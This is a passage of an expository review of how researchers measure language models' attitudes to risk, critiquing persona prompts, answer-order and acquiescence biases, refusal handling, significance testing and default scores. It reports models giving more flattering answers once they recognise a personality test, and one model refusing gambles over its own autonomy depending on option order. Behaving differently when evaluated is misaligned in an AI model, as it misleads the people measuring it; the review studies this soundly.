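The Schwab questions about time horizon and investment knowledge are less directly related to the label, and the answers of the three models in the study by Cho and colleagues followed different patterns. As the label went from risk-averse to risk-seeking, GPT-4o gave longer time horizons. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a shorter one when the label was risk-seeking, and Llama 3.1 70B's answer changed little. On investment knowledge, GPT-4o and Llama changed their answers with the label, while Gemini gave the same answer every time.

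None of these answers is clearly wrong, since neither topic is itself an attitude to risk. Such items avoid circularity, but they show what a model associates with the label, not whether it has understood the label. Choices between gambles are probably the most useful items, because they don't repeat the label and the definition of risk aversion still determines which answers fit.

Several paraphrases of each persona can show whether a result depends on one word. Wang and colleagues averaged over their five wordings for each tone and also plotted the scores for each wording. But the retiree and the parent are different people with different needs, so a gap between their scores may not come from the wording. A stricter test would keep the person the same and change only the words. For instance, one version could replace "risk-averse" with "prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average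 payoff", which does not contain the word "risk".

A researcher can also test five or more personas, graded from risk-averse to risk-seeking, to see whether the score rises step by step or jumps from one extreme to the other. Two opposite personas can show only that the score moves in both directions.

### A graded set checked against choices

Okada and colleagues needed agents with different attitudes to risk for an experiment on joint decisions. Before pairing any agents, they tested eight candidate personas on agents working alone. Every agent was a separate copy of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model from late 2024.

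The researchers based the form of the personas on the theory of planned behaviour. In this psychological theory, attitudes, social norms and a sense of control shape people's intentions, which in turn shape their actions. Each persona therefore combines an attitude to risk with an intention. They chose this theory partly because Kocielnik and colleagues had found that questions about specific intentions predicted models' choices better than questions about broad personality traits. That finding was about questionnaires, so it does not show that personas work better when they describe intentions.

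In the test, an agent chose one of nine locations in a line, with a predator at the far end. Location 1 was worth 1 point, location 2 was worth 4, and so on up to 81 points for location 9. The agent lost 10 points if it was attacked. Over 120 rounds, it had to learn how likely an attack was at each location. It played 60 rounds with each of two predators, one more dangerous than the other. The personas did not mention the game.

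Okada and colleagues then estimated a number θ (theta) for each agent from its choices. In their model, the value of a location is

value = (chance of no attack) × reward^θ − (chance of attack) × 10^θ.

An agent with θ = 1 is risk-neutral and maximises its average points. An agent is risk-averse if θ is below 1 and risk-loving if θ is above 1. For gains alone, θ equals 1 − r in the CRRA formula.

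Suppose location 3 is safe 90 per cent of the time and location 6 is safe 60 per cent. With θ = 1, their values are 7.1 and 17.6, so the agent goes to location 6. With θ = 0.33, the values are about 1.6 and 1.1, so it goes to location 3. With θ = 0, every reward counts the same, so only safety matters.

The researchers ran 50 agents with each persona. The table lists the personas in shortened form, from the lowest average θ to the highest.

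| Persona, shortened | Average θ | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risk is wise; takes the safe, sure option | 0.00 | dropped |
| Risk-taking is generally unwise; leans towards the safer option | 0.00 | dropped |
| The highest average payoff is best; weighs gain and loss evenly | 0.33 | kept as "averse" |
| A fair risk is worth taking if the reward justifies it | 0.57 | dropped |
| Weighs risk and safety about equally | 0.70 | kept as "neutral" |
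| Risk-taking is generally worthwhile; leans towards the bolder option | 1.40 | kept as "risky" |
| Moderate risks are generally worthwhile; leans towards the bolder option | 1.43 | dropped |
| Risks for a larger reward are worthwhile; takes the bold option | 1.46 | dropped |

Five of these personas formed a ladder from cautious to bold. The rank correlation between an agent's place on the ladder and its θ was high, at 0.94, but the steps were very uneven. With either of the two most cautious personas, every agent stayed at location 1 in every round, even though one of these personas only "leans" towards safety. The researchers dropped both as inert. At the other end, the persona that leans towards the bold option and the one that firmly intends to take it gave nearly the same result. No persona produced a θ between 0.70 and 1.40, so none made the agents approximately risk-neutral.

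The persona that the researchers kept as "averse" was not on the original ladder. Its wording describes the best choice as "the one with the highest average payoff", which is almost the definition of risk neutrality. Yet its agents had an average θ of 0.33, well into the risk-averse range. These agents may have had trouble learning the chances of attack, in which case the low θ reflects how they explored the locations as well as their attitude to risk.

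This hardly matters for the experiment on pairs, since the researchers needed agents that behaved differently and got them, with three averages that lie on both sides of the 0.74 that the same method gave for 764 people. It would matter a great deal in a questionnaire study, because a model that followed the "averse" wording literally would choose the long shot on the game show and get the maximum score. The same persona could then count as cautious in one test and bold in the other.

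The "neutral" persona may have barely changed the model's default behaviour. Its θ of 0.70 is risk-averse by the researchers' own definition, and close to the 0.65 they measured in 100 agents with no persona. Because they tested only one model and one wording for each persona, we can't tell whether the personas' θ values result from the attitudes or from the particular sentences used to describe them.

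In a smaller pilot, Okada and colleagues compared their approach with two alternatives, using five grades of each and ten agents per grade. One alternative used direct labels such as "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person". The other used statements about the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

| Type of persona | Rank correlation with θ | Range of average θ |
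|---|---|---|
| Attitude and intention | 0.92 | 0.00 to 1.34 |
| Direct label | 0.93 | 0.00 to 1.35 |
| Big Five statements | 0.88 | 0.07 to 0.92 |

On these figures, the direct labels worked as well as the longer personas. The researchers preferred the longer personas because those specify what the agent intends to do when it faces a risk. They rejected the Big Five statements because the statements had a narrower range and also affected how the agents learned. The second reason is weak, since the agents' learning varied with all three types of persona in the pilot.

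The narrow range is a drawback for anyone who wants very different agents, but the Big Five statements are less circular. A persona that describes general personality does not tell the model which option to choose, so a shift in the model's choices is harder to dismiss as instruction-following. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) offers some independent evidence of such shifts. It reports that changing Big Five traits, above all openness, affected risk-taking in several models. The more advanced models followed the pattern found in people, while the less advanced ones did so inconsistently.

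## Repeated runs, answer order, refusals and familiar tests

After choosing a questionnaire and writing a prompt, a researcher still has to decide how to put the questions to the model and how to record its answers. Some of these seemingly minor decisions can change a score substantially.

### One conversation or many

Ouyang and colleagues sent each question on its own, with nothing before it. In each run, Cho and colleagues asked the seven Schwab questions one after another in a single conversation. A third option is to put the whole questionnaire into one prompt.

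In a continuing conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the input for the next one. If an early answer happens to report extensive investment knowledge, bolder answers may become more probable later in that run. Scores on the questions then tend to be high or low together, so the total varies more between runs than it would if each question were asked separately. Asking questions separately avoids this, but the model then can't keep its answers consistent with earlier ones, as a person filling in a form would.

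### Sampled answers and token probabilities

A researcher can read a model's answer probabilities directly instead of sampling many answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) did this in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* with 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3. They used 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. Each prompt ended with "Answer:", and the researchers recorded the probability that the next token (a word or piece of a word) would be A, B and so on. They then divided each of these probabilities by their sum, so that the total was 100 per cent.

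Suppose a model assigns a probability of 30 per cent to answer A, 15 to B and 5 to C. The other 50 per cent goes to different words, such as the opening of a refusal. Dividing each answer's probability by the three answers' total of 50 per cent gives 60, 30 and 10 per cent. A single request yields this whole distribution with no sampling error, but the result no longer shows the likely refusals.

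The method also needs access to the token probabilities. OpenAI's interface showed them for only the five most probable tokens, so the researchers had to estimate the rest. They cite evidence from 2024 that a model's multiple-choice answer may differ from what it writes when it can answer freely.

Temperature affects the results whenever a researcher samples a model's answers. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli, 2023) used a temperature of 0.01, which almost always produces the most probable answer. This makes the results repeatable, but a model that gives "yes" a probability of 51 per cent then looks the same as one that gives it 99 per cent.

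### What the spread between runs measures

In the earlier example of a model that answers the same question with 7, 6 or 5, the answers average 6.45 with a standard deviation of 0.74 at temperature 1, and 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.53 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the answers do not vary.

The spread between runs of a model depends on its sampling temperature, while the spread in a human sample comes from people with different attitudes, incomes and experience. Comparing the two is therefore a mistake, even when the numbers are similar. Having one model play many people doesn't solve the problem. An earlier study estimated the reliability of a personality test by giving Google's PaLM model a range of personas, but Gupta and colleagues object that this is like asking one person to take the test repeatedly in different roles.

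The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. The Mistral model's default answers have a standard deviation of 1.17, so the standard error of their average is 0.12 after 100 runs and would be 0.52 after five.

*Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* used only five runs to test whether models have stable attitudes to risk, and took the small spread as evidence that they do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's DOSPERT totals ranged from 38 to 40 per cent of the maximum, and Llama 3.2 3B's from 58 to 64. The study's reported average of 70.19 for Claude lies outside that range and must be an error. Totals over 50 items vary little partly because chance differences on individual items cancel out. The runs show that a model gives similar totals when the prompt stays the same, but they did not test whether its answers survive a change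 of wording or answer order, as a stable attitude should.

### Order and labels of the options

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested order by presenting each question with its answers in every possible arrangement, or in a large sample of arrangements where there were too many. They measured what they call A-bias:

A-bias = (average probability of choosing the option labelled A) − 1/k,

where k is the number of options. With four options, a model that attended only to their content would choose A 25 per cent of the time on average. If it chose A 70 per cent of the time, its A-bias would be 45 percentage points.

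All 43 models had a substantial bias toward the answer labeled A. The bias was strongest in the small models, and training models to follow instructions did not remove it. It was partly a bias toward the letter itself, since it persisted when the researchers moved the label A away from first place.

The usual remedy is to average the answers over all orders. When the researchers did this, the base models, which had no chat training, chose each option about equally often, whatever the question. A model that always picks option A, for example, will choose each of two answers half the time when their order is shuffled. Averaging removes the order bias, but the model may have no underlying opinion to measure.

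A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options of a risk questionnaire looks moderate. On the Eckel-Grossman task, for example, its answers would average 3.5, the midpoint of the six gambles. Before calling such a model moderate, a researcher should check whether it keeps choosing the same gamble when that gamble's position in the list changes.

Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the three labels in their direct question, but they do not report shuffling the options in the Eckel-Grossman task, where A is the safest. ChatGLM-6B, a small model from 2023, chose A in all 100 runs. Yet it described itself as risk-neutral in 86 per cent of its answers and gave the stock market fund an average of 7.4 out of 10. A habit of answering A fits these results better than extreme caution does, though caution could also explain the choice of A.

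Later work found strong order effects in the opposite direction. *QSTN* (2025), which presents software for giving questionnaires to models, summarises its developers' earlier tests of nine models. All nine favoured an answer more when it came last than when it came first. Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it came last rather than first. Larger models such as Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed smaller effects.

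On the Grable and Lytton scale, a model that always chooses the first option gets a low score, and one that always chooses the last gets a high score. Running the questionnaire again with the options reversed would reveal either habit.

*QSTN* also found that models tend to choose the middle of a scale. On 11-point scales, 89 per cent of the models chose the middle category significantly more often, compared with 67 per cent on five-point scales. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo answered 5 on the 0-to-10 question in every run, which could reflect either a moderate attitude to risk or a preference for the midpoint.

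### Rewording and reversed scales

Gupta and colleagues gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models 300 statements from a Big Five personality test, 60 for each trait. They asked for answers in three ways, each taken from a different published study. The first labeled the answers with letters, the second labeled them with numbers, and the third asked for a score from 1 to 5 and explained only the ends of the scale. They then repeated each version with the options or the scale reversed.

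ChatGPT's average extraversion score, on a range of 1 to 5, was 4.57 with letters, 3.22 with numbers and 2.47 with the plain scale, so the same model could appear strongly extraverted or mildly introverted depending on the format. Scores differed more between the letter format and the plain scale than between traits. All five traits scored between 3.72 and 4.57 with letters, and between 2.47 and 2.68 with the plain scale.

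On the plain scale, ChatGPT scored 2.47 for extraversion when 1 meant "agree" and 3.60 when 1 meant "disagree". If the researchers counted agreement as a high score both times, consistent answers would have produced equal scores. Instead, the two scores add up to about 6, as they do for each of the other traits. The cause may be that ChatGPT gave much the same numbers whichever end of the scale meant "agree", since the two scores would then add up to about 6.

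The 0-to-10 risk question may have a similar problem. Nine of the 50 models that Ouyang and colleagues tested answered 7 in all 100 runs. Of these nine, Gemini 1.5 Pro always described itself as risk-averse, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat always as risk-neutral and Sea-Lion-7B-Instruct always as risk-loving. The answer 7 therefore seems unlikely to measure willingness to take risks in all three. Reversing the scale, so that 0 means "very willing", would be a simple check. A model with a real attitude should then answer 3 instead of 7.

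Changes to a question that don't affect its meaning can still affect a model's answers. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), changing the order of the options shifted Llama 2 13B's answers by 45.8 on the study's scale, and adding typing errors to the same questions shifted them by about 12.

### Leaning towards yes or no

Some people agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Models have similar biases, but not always towards agreement. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Llama 2 7B shifted slightly towards agreement, by 1.9, while the 13B version shifted 11.9 the other way.

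Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that phrasing questions as yes-or-no changed the answers across models, tasks and three languages. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that Braun's models leaned towards "no" in English. Its own tests, which included current reasoning models, found some strong leanings towards "yes" and others towards "no", so the problem apparently persists in newer models.

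A model that says "yes" 80 per cent of the time regardless of content will seem cautious when asked whether it prefers bonds to stocks, and bold when asked whether it prefers stocks to bonds. Asking both questions reveals this bias. DOSPERT has no such check, because every item describes a risky act and a higher rating always raises the score. Any tendency to favour one end of the scale therefore biases the total.

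*Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* placed similar statements far apart in its 106-item ethical questionnaire, such as "taking home" office supplies and "stealing" them, and compared the answers. This can detect careless answering but not a tendency to give low ratings, which would affect both items equally. The word "stealing" might also lower the rating by itself.

Calibration is one way to correct for a model's tendency to favor "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. A researcher replaces the question with text with no content, measures how probable "yes" is, and adjusts the answers to the real questions accordingly. Earlier research suggests that this often works.

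### Socially desirable answers and recognised tests

People also tend to give answers that others will approve of. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) tested models for this tendency with a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They presented one to 20 statements at a time and opened a new conversation for each batch.

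GPT-4's answers became more flattering as the batches of statements grew. Its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 with single statements to 4.20 with batches of 20, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. On average, the five traits moved by 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. Between batches of one and ten, the shift was 1.06 for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2.

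The researchers' explanation is that more statements make the type of test easier to identify. Given five statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 did so 45 per cent of the time, and its answers shifted less. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey shifted its answers to single statements about as much as presenting five at once. This is fairly strong evidence for the explanation, because the researchers revealed the type of test without adding any statements.

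A tendency to agree explains at most part of the shift. When the researchers reversed the wording of every statement, the shift fell from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. Cronbach's alpha was above 0.8 for every trait, but this does not rule out the shift, because a model that moves all its answers in the approved direction is also consistent.

The socially approved answer is less obvious for risk, because people generally admire prudence with money and health but also some boldness in a career. Salecha and colleagues suspect that the bias may be absent from tests that are less well known or invite less social judgement. If so, DOSPERT's ethical items are probably the most susceptible to it and plain gambles the least. In a run by Cho and colleagues, the model had already seen six other questions before the last Schwab question, which may well be enough to identify the test. Asking each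 question separately and comparing the results would show whether this changes the answers. The models in the personality experiment date from 2024 or earlier, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models.

A model may also remember a particular questionnaire, which is different from recognising a type of test. Schwab publishes its form with the points for each answer, and the Grable and Lytton scale is also public. A model trained on them could play a risk-averse person by recalling which answers score lowest, without weighing any gamble.

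Salecha and colleagues found a similar shift after paraphrasing the personality statements, so memory of the exact wording does not explain their result. Paraphrasing is a weaker check for a risk questionnaire, because the prizes and odds would still identify the item. A better check would use new gambles with different amounts, odds and settings, but with the average payoffs in the same order. If the model's choices follow the same pattern, the model is probably not just recalling the original.

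### Refusals

Gupta and colleagues could not get GPT-4 or PaLM to answer personality statements, while Salecha and colleagues got answers from GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Refusal therefore depends on the prompt and the model version, and researchers have to decide how to handle refusals.

Ouyang and colleagues dropped refusals to their direct question, but in the Gneezy-Potters task they replaced each refusal with the model's average stake. *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* recorded "Refusal" instead of a score when Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer the paper's ethical questionnaire.

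An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Two models each get the 0-to-10 question 100 times. Model A answers 7 in 30 runs, answers 5 in another 30 and refuses in 40. Model B answers 5 every time.

| Treatment of refusals | Model A: average | Model A: standard deviation | Model B: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 6.0 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| Replace them with the model's average | 6.0 | 0.77 | 5.0 |
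| Count them as 0, complete unwillingness | 3.6 | 3.04 | 5.0 |

Model A scores as more risk-seeking than Model B if the researcher drops the refusals, but as more cautious if each refusal counts as 0. Replacing each refusal with the average of the model's other answers leaves its score unchanged but lowers the standard error from 0.13 to 0.08. The score then looks more precise, although the 40 added answers contain no information.

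Counting a refusal as 0 is also hard to justify, because declining to discuss one's preferences is not the same as avoiding risk. The safest course is to report the refusal rate next to the average. A researcher can also give bounds for the average. If the 40 missing answers could be anywhere from 0 to 10, Model A's true average is between 3.6 and 7.6.

More runs can replace the number of answers lost to refusals, but if refusals are linked to caution, the remaining answers are still a biased selection. Ouyang and colleagues retrained five models to be more harmless, helpful and honest. Some of these then refused more often, so the researchers raised the number of runs per model from 100 to 500. They got 2,308 answers to the 0-to-10 question and 2,131 to the Gneezy-Potters task, out of a possible 2,500 for each, which leaves 8 and 15 per cent missing.

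Raw counts also help readers spot errors. One of the study's tables gives the Mistral model's self-descriptions as 42 per cent risk-averse, 54 per cent risk-neutral and 4 per cent risk-loving. Another lists 35 risk-averse answers, no risk-neutral ones, 54 risk-loving ones and 11 refusals. These cannot be the same 100 runs, so either a repeat gave a very different result or one table contains a mistake.

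### Why almost every difference is significant

A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Suppose two prompts produce average answers of 7.0 and 7.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 100 runs per prompt, the standard error of the difference is

0.2 × √(2/100) = 0.028.

The difference of a tenth of a point on an eleven-point scale is 3.5 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 2,000 attempts. With five runs per prompt, the same difference would be far from statistically significant, but it is trivial in size with either number of runs.

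Cho and colleagues compared three models question by question, and most of the p-values round to 0.0000. For Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, this was true of three of the five risk questions. But the two models had similar average risk scores, 20.00 and 19.68 out of 44, because their differences on individual questions largely cancelled out. The low p-values are evidence that the two models answer differently, but not that one is noticeably more willing to take risks.

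Some tests fail when a model's answers are all identical. Analysis of variance, one of the two tests in the study, divides the variation between groups by the variation within them. If every answer in every group is the same, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the software prints "nan", for "not a number". Cho and colleagues treat this as accepting the hypothesis of no difference, but the test has produced no result. Reporting that all the answers were the same would be clearer. For one Gemini question, the table shows "nan" for analysis of variance but 0.0000 for the other test, so the answers to that question can't all have been identical.

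Gupta and colleagues set the temperature near zero and compared scores across the 60 statements for each trait instead of across repeated runs. ChatGPT's scores differed significantly in 29 of 30 comparisons and Llama 2 70B's in 19. They treated the two sets of 60 scores as independent, although both came from the same statements, so a paired test would have suited the data better. The gaps of one or two points on a five-point scale are more persuasive than the number of significant results.

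Paraphrases measure an uncertainty that repeated runs of one prompt leave out. If answers vary between wordings with a standard deviation of s₁ and between runs of the same wording with a standard deviation of s₂, then m wordings with n runs each give an average with a standard error of

√(s₁²/m + s₂²/(mn)).

If s₁ is 1.0 and s₂ is 0.5 (invented values), one wording with 100 runs has a standard error of 1.00, while ten wordings with ten runs each have a standard error of 0.32 for the same number of requests. A researcher who used only one wording would not notice the larger error, because the standard error calculated from the runs alone would be 0.05. A difference between two prompts deserves attention when it is large compared with the differences between paraphrases of each prompt.

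## What models answer when no attitude to risk is assigned

In one of the broadest surveys of default attitudes to risk, Ouyang and colleagues gave 50 models five tasks, 100 times each, without saying how much risk to accept. The tasks were the choice between three labels, the 0-to-10 question, the Gneezy-Potters bet, the Eckel-Grossman gambles, and the division of money between a stock market fund and Treasury bonds. The models were versions available in January 2025, ranging from small free models such as SmolLM-360M to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Newer models have since overtaken this generation.

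### The default answers of 50 models

On average across the 50 models, about 48 per cent of answers, excluding refusals, gave the label "risk-averse", 36 per cent "risk-neutral" and 15 per cent "risk-loving". Twenty-three models chose "risk-averse" in more than half of their answers. Eight of these, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose it every time. Eighteen models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly chose "risk-neutral". The five that mostly chose "risk-loving" were all small.

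On the 0-to-10 question, the models' averages run from 0.00 to 8.11, but 36 of the 50 models lie between 5 and about 7. The 0.00 is an outlier from Baichuan2-7B-Chat, which gave that answer in all 100 runs yet staked an average of $5.90 out of $10 in the Gneezy-Potters bet. The next lowest average is 4.08, for Claude 3 Opus. Zephyr-7B-Beta had the highest average, which Ouyang and colleagues take as a sign of a risk-loving attitude, although the model answered that it was risk-averse in 99 per cent of its responses to the direct question.

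The models differed more in the choice tasks. Average stakes in the Gneezy-Potters bet ranged from $0, for two of Google's Gemma 2 models, to $9.56, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The mean over all models was $4.34, which corresponds to a CRRA coefficient of about 0.16, or mild risk aversion. Average Eckel-Grossman scores covered the entire scale from 1 to 6, and average allocations to the stock market fund ranged from 1.9 to 9.0 out of 10.

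Some of these averages combine very different stakes. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, staked $4.10 on average, but it must have staked either everything or nothing in nearly every run. The standard deviation of its stakes was 4.85, and the highest possible for stakes between $0 and $10 with that average is 4.92. The ambiguous wording of the bet could explain this split, because a model that maximises its average payoff would stake everything under one reading of the prize and nothing under the other.

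Some rows of the results may also contain errors. Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B have the same average and standard deviation in three of the five tasks, which suggests a copying error. Yi-6B-Chat's stakes have a standard deviation of 6.46, which is impossible if every stake was between $0 and $10.

### Do the rankings survive larger stakes?

Ouyang and colleagues repeated the three tasks involving money with 10 and 100 times the original amounts. They ranked the models from most cautious to boldest each time and compared the rankings. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the new ranking that the original ranking accounts for. R² is 1 if the order stayed the same and 0 if the two rankings were unrelated.

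| Task | Stakes × 10 | Stakes × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock market fund or bonds | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Gneezy-Potters | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Eckel-Grossman | 0.64 | 0.45 |

The researchers conclude that the models have inherent preferences that do not depend on the sums involved. The evidence is strongest in the fund task, but that is also where it is easiest to look consistent. The answer is always a number from 0 to 10, whatever the endowment, so a model that tended to give the same number would keep its rank. In the other two tasks, the original ranking accounts for only about half of the variation in most comparisons, so many models must have changed places.

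### Does alignment tuning make models more cautious?

Alignment tuning is further training that makes a model more helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it also makes models risk-averse, because models that ranked safer on a public leaderboard tended to be more cautious. That link is weak, with an R² of about 0.09 for both the 0-to-10 question and the fund task, and an experiment provides better evidence.

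The researchers tuned five models: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. They used 178 short exchanges from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. Of the exchanges, 58 concern harmlessness, 59 helpfulness and 61 honesty. Each has a good and a bad reply, and the researchers trained the models to imitate the good one. If the user asks how to make a bomb, for example, the good reply declines and the bad one gives instructions.

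The researchers also tuned three versions of the Mistral model, each on one principle. The table shows the average scores at the original stakes.

| Version of Mistral | 0-to-10 question | Stake out of $10 | Eckel-Grossman (1–6) | Share in fund (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.28 | 5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Harmless | 6.27 | 3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
| Helpful | 7.02 | 4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Honest | 6.03 | 3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
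| All three | 4.05 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

Ouyang and colleagues combined the five models by comparing the change in each risk score with the change in an ethics score, the percentage of questions about good and bad replies that the model answered correctly. When the ethics score rose by ten percentage points, the answer to the 0-to-10 question fell by 0.45, the stake by 81 cents, the Eckel-Grossman score by 0.51 and the allocation to the fund by 0.26. Their headline estimate, that a 10 per cent rise in ethics lowers risk appetite by 2 to 8 per cent, expresses these falls as percentages of a ten-point scale, not of the model's previous score. The Eckel-Grossman scale spans only five points, so the fall there is 10 per cent of the range.

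The experiment shows that tuning changed the answers, since the researchers gave the same model the same questions before and after. It is less clear that the ethical content caused the change. A control would have helped, such as a version tuned on 178 exchanges of similar length and style about neutral topics, or one tuned on the bad replies. Without one, we can't separate the effect of ethical content from the effect of tuning on any small set of polite conversations. The researchers did rule out the simple explanation that the model became more cautious because the tuning examples contained the word "risk". The word appears only in some of the harmlessness examples, but the versions tuned on helpfulness or honesty alone also became more cautious in some tasks.

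However, both of those versions put more money into the stock market fund than the original did, and the helpful version also rated itself as more willing to take risks. In the Eckel-Grossman task, the helpful, honest and fully tuned versions all chose option B in every run, which may reflect caution or just a tendency to answer "B".

Tuning may also have damaged the Mistral model in other ways. Ouyang and colleagues tested 13 abilities before and after tuning and found little change in most of them across the five models. But Mistral's score fell from 70 to 17 per cent for recognising sentiment and from 33 to 10 per cent for riddles. The researchers acknowledge that the drop in sentiment recognition may have made the model more pessimistic.

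They also had the Mistral versions read companies' calls with investors and predict changes in capital spending on a scale from −1 (substantial decrease) to 1 (substantial increase). The average prediction fell from 0.124 for the original to 0.001 for the fully tuned version, which they interpret as excessive caution. But "no change" and "no information is provided" both count as 0, and at least half of the fully tuned version's predictions were exactly 0. The model may therefore have become worse at finding the relevant information rather than more cautious.

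Ethics scores near 50 per cent are hard to interpret because the questions offer two replies, so guessing would give about the same result. The original Mistral scored between 47 and 56 per cent on the three principles, and Llama 3.1 8B between 49 and 59. These models may have had poor ethics, or they may have been unable to handle the test. If they were unable to handle it, part of the rise after tuning reflects practice with this type of question.

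The estimate of 2 to 8 per cent also depends on only five models. Each model contributes up to 500 answers per task but only one change in ethics score, so there are five data points for the relationship between ethics scores and answers. Mistral's ethics score rose the most, by 47 points, while its answer to the 0-to-10 question fell by 2.23, or 0.47 for every ten points. This is almost the same as the estimate for all five models. GPT-4o contributes little, because its ethics score was already high and fell slightly after tuning. Ouyang and colleagues adjusted their standard errors for repeated answers from the same model, but the usual adjustment is unreliable with so few models. They also report only one fully tuned version of each model, so the 500 runs do not measure how much the result would vary with a different set of tuning examples.

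The researchers dropped missing answers, but refusals cannot explain the whole effect, because the Eckel-Grossman task has no missing answers and still shows a clear fall. Refusals matter more for the largest estimate, the 8 per cent fall in the Gneezy-Potters bet, where 15 per cent of the answers are missing. The true fall there is larger than the estimate if a tuned model refused mainly when it would have staked very little, and smaller if it refused mainly when it would have staked a lot.

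In the 2024 version of the study, Ouyang and colleagues tested 30 models with two measures, the direct question and a bet with an even chance of doubling or losing the stake. They tuned only Mistral, and 98 per cent of the tuned model's answers described it as risk-averse. The later version adds four tuned models, which makes it less likely that the effect is specific to Mistral. It also uses a better bet. The old bet had an average gain of zero, so risk neutrality did not favour any particular stake.

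### Five areas of life

In 2024, *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* tested 12 models on more than financial risk, using its own 50-item version of DOSPERT. The models included GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several small open models. The scores below are percentages of the maximum, so the lowest possible score is 20. The last column converts the average back to the original ratings, where 1 means "extremely unlikely" and 3 means "not sure".

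| Area | Lowest model | Highest model | Average of 12 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recreational | 52 | 82 | 69.5 | 3.5 |
| Social | 52 | 74 | 66.0 | 3.3 |
| Financial | 36 | 80 | 55.0 | 2.8 |
| Health and safety | 20 | 52 | 33.0 | 1.7 |
| Ethical | 20 | 28 | 22.3 | 1.1 |

All 12 models were more willing to take social and recreational risks than health or ethical ones. The study calls them adventurous in the first two areas, but their average ratings there are only slightly above "not sure". The models differed most on financial risks, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36 and Llama 3.2 3B scored 80. Qwen2.5 7B was more willing to take financial risks than any other kind.

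Five models gave all ten of DOSPERT's ethical items the lowest rating, and another four scored one point above the minimum. With most models at or near the minimum, the scale cannot rank them. The same study's 106-item ethical questionnaire separates them better because it includes petty offences such as stepping on the seats of public transport. ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, scored the minimum on DOSPERT's ethical items, and GPT-4 Turbo scored one point higher. But on the longer questionnaire, where the minimum is 14.3, ERNIE scored 31.8 and GPT-4 Turbo only 16.2.

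The average of 70.19 given for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's repeated DOSPERT runs is wrong, and would make the most cautious model look like the boldest. Judging by the minimum, median and maximum of the five runs, the true average is between 38.6 and 39.0.

### Models of 2026

No one seems to have published default questionnaire scores for models released in 2026. The nearest substitute is a set of choice tasks in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026). Nine models, most of them from 2026, chose between a sure number of tokens and a gamble with an average payoff of ten. The researchers raised the sure amount one token at a time to find each model's certainty equivalent. A risk-neutral model turns down a sure nine and has no reason to turn down a sure ten, so an estimate of about 9.5 indicates risk neutrality.

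When the tokens were for the model itself, seven of the nine models had certainty equivalents between 9.5 and 9.7, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 5 was slightly risk-averse at 9.1, and the older Llama 4 Maverick was slightly risk-loving at 10.4. Earlier models were more cautious in a similar task. GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.6, compared with 9.3 for GPT-5.1.

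Models were nearly risk-neutral over a few tokens but more cautious over large sums. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when gambles were worth $10 on average, but when they were worth $10 million, it accepted a sure amount about 8 per cent below the average payoff. For Claude Sonnet 5, this discount grew from about 10 per cent to 24 per cent. Every model can become more cautious without the ranking changing, so a default score needs to be reported with the stakes used to measure it.

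Mikaelson and colleagues also varied the wording, format and order of the options. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed, while those for Claude Opus 5 changed by up to 1.5 tokens. The researchers describe Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but their figures measure spread, so its larger figures mean it was the least stable.

The researchers had to exclude Claude Opus 5.5 from their analysis because of its refusals. Opus 5 had refused none of its 17,750 requests. Opus 5.5 refused every time the tokens were for itself. When asked to choose between a fixed degree of autonomy and a gamble on more, it refused 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 per cent when the fixed option came first. Any default stance calculated from its remaining answers would therefore depend heavily on the order of the options.

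### A disposition or a character?

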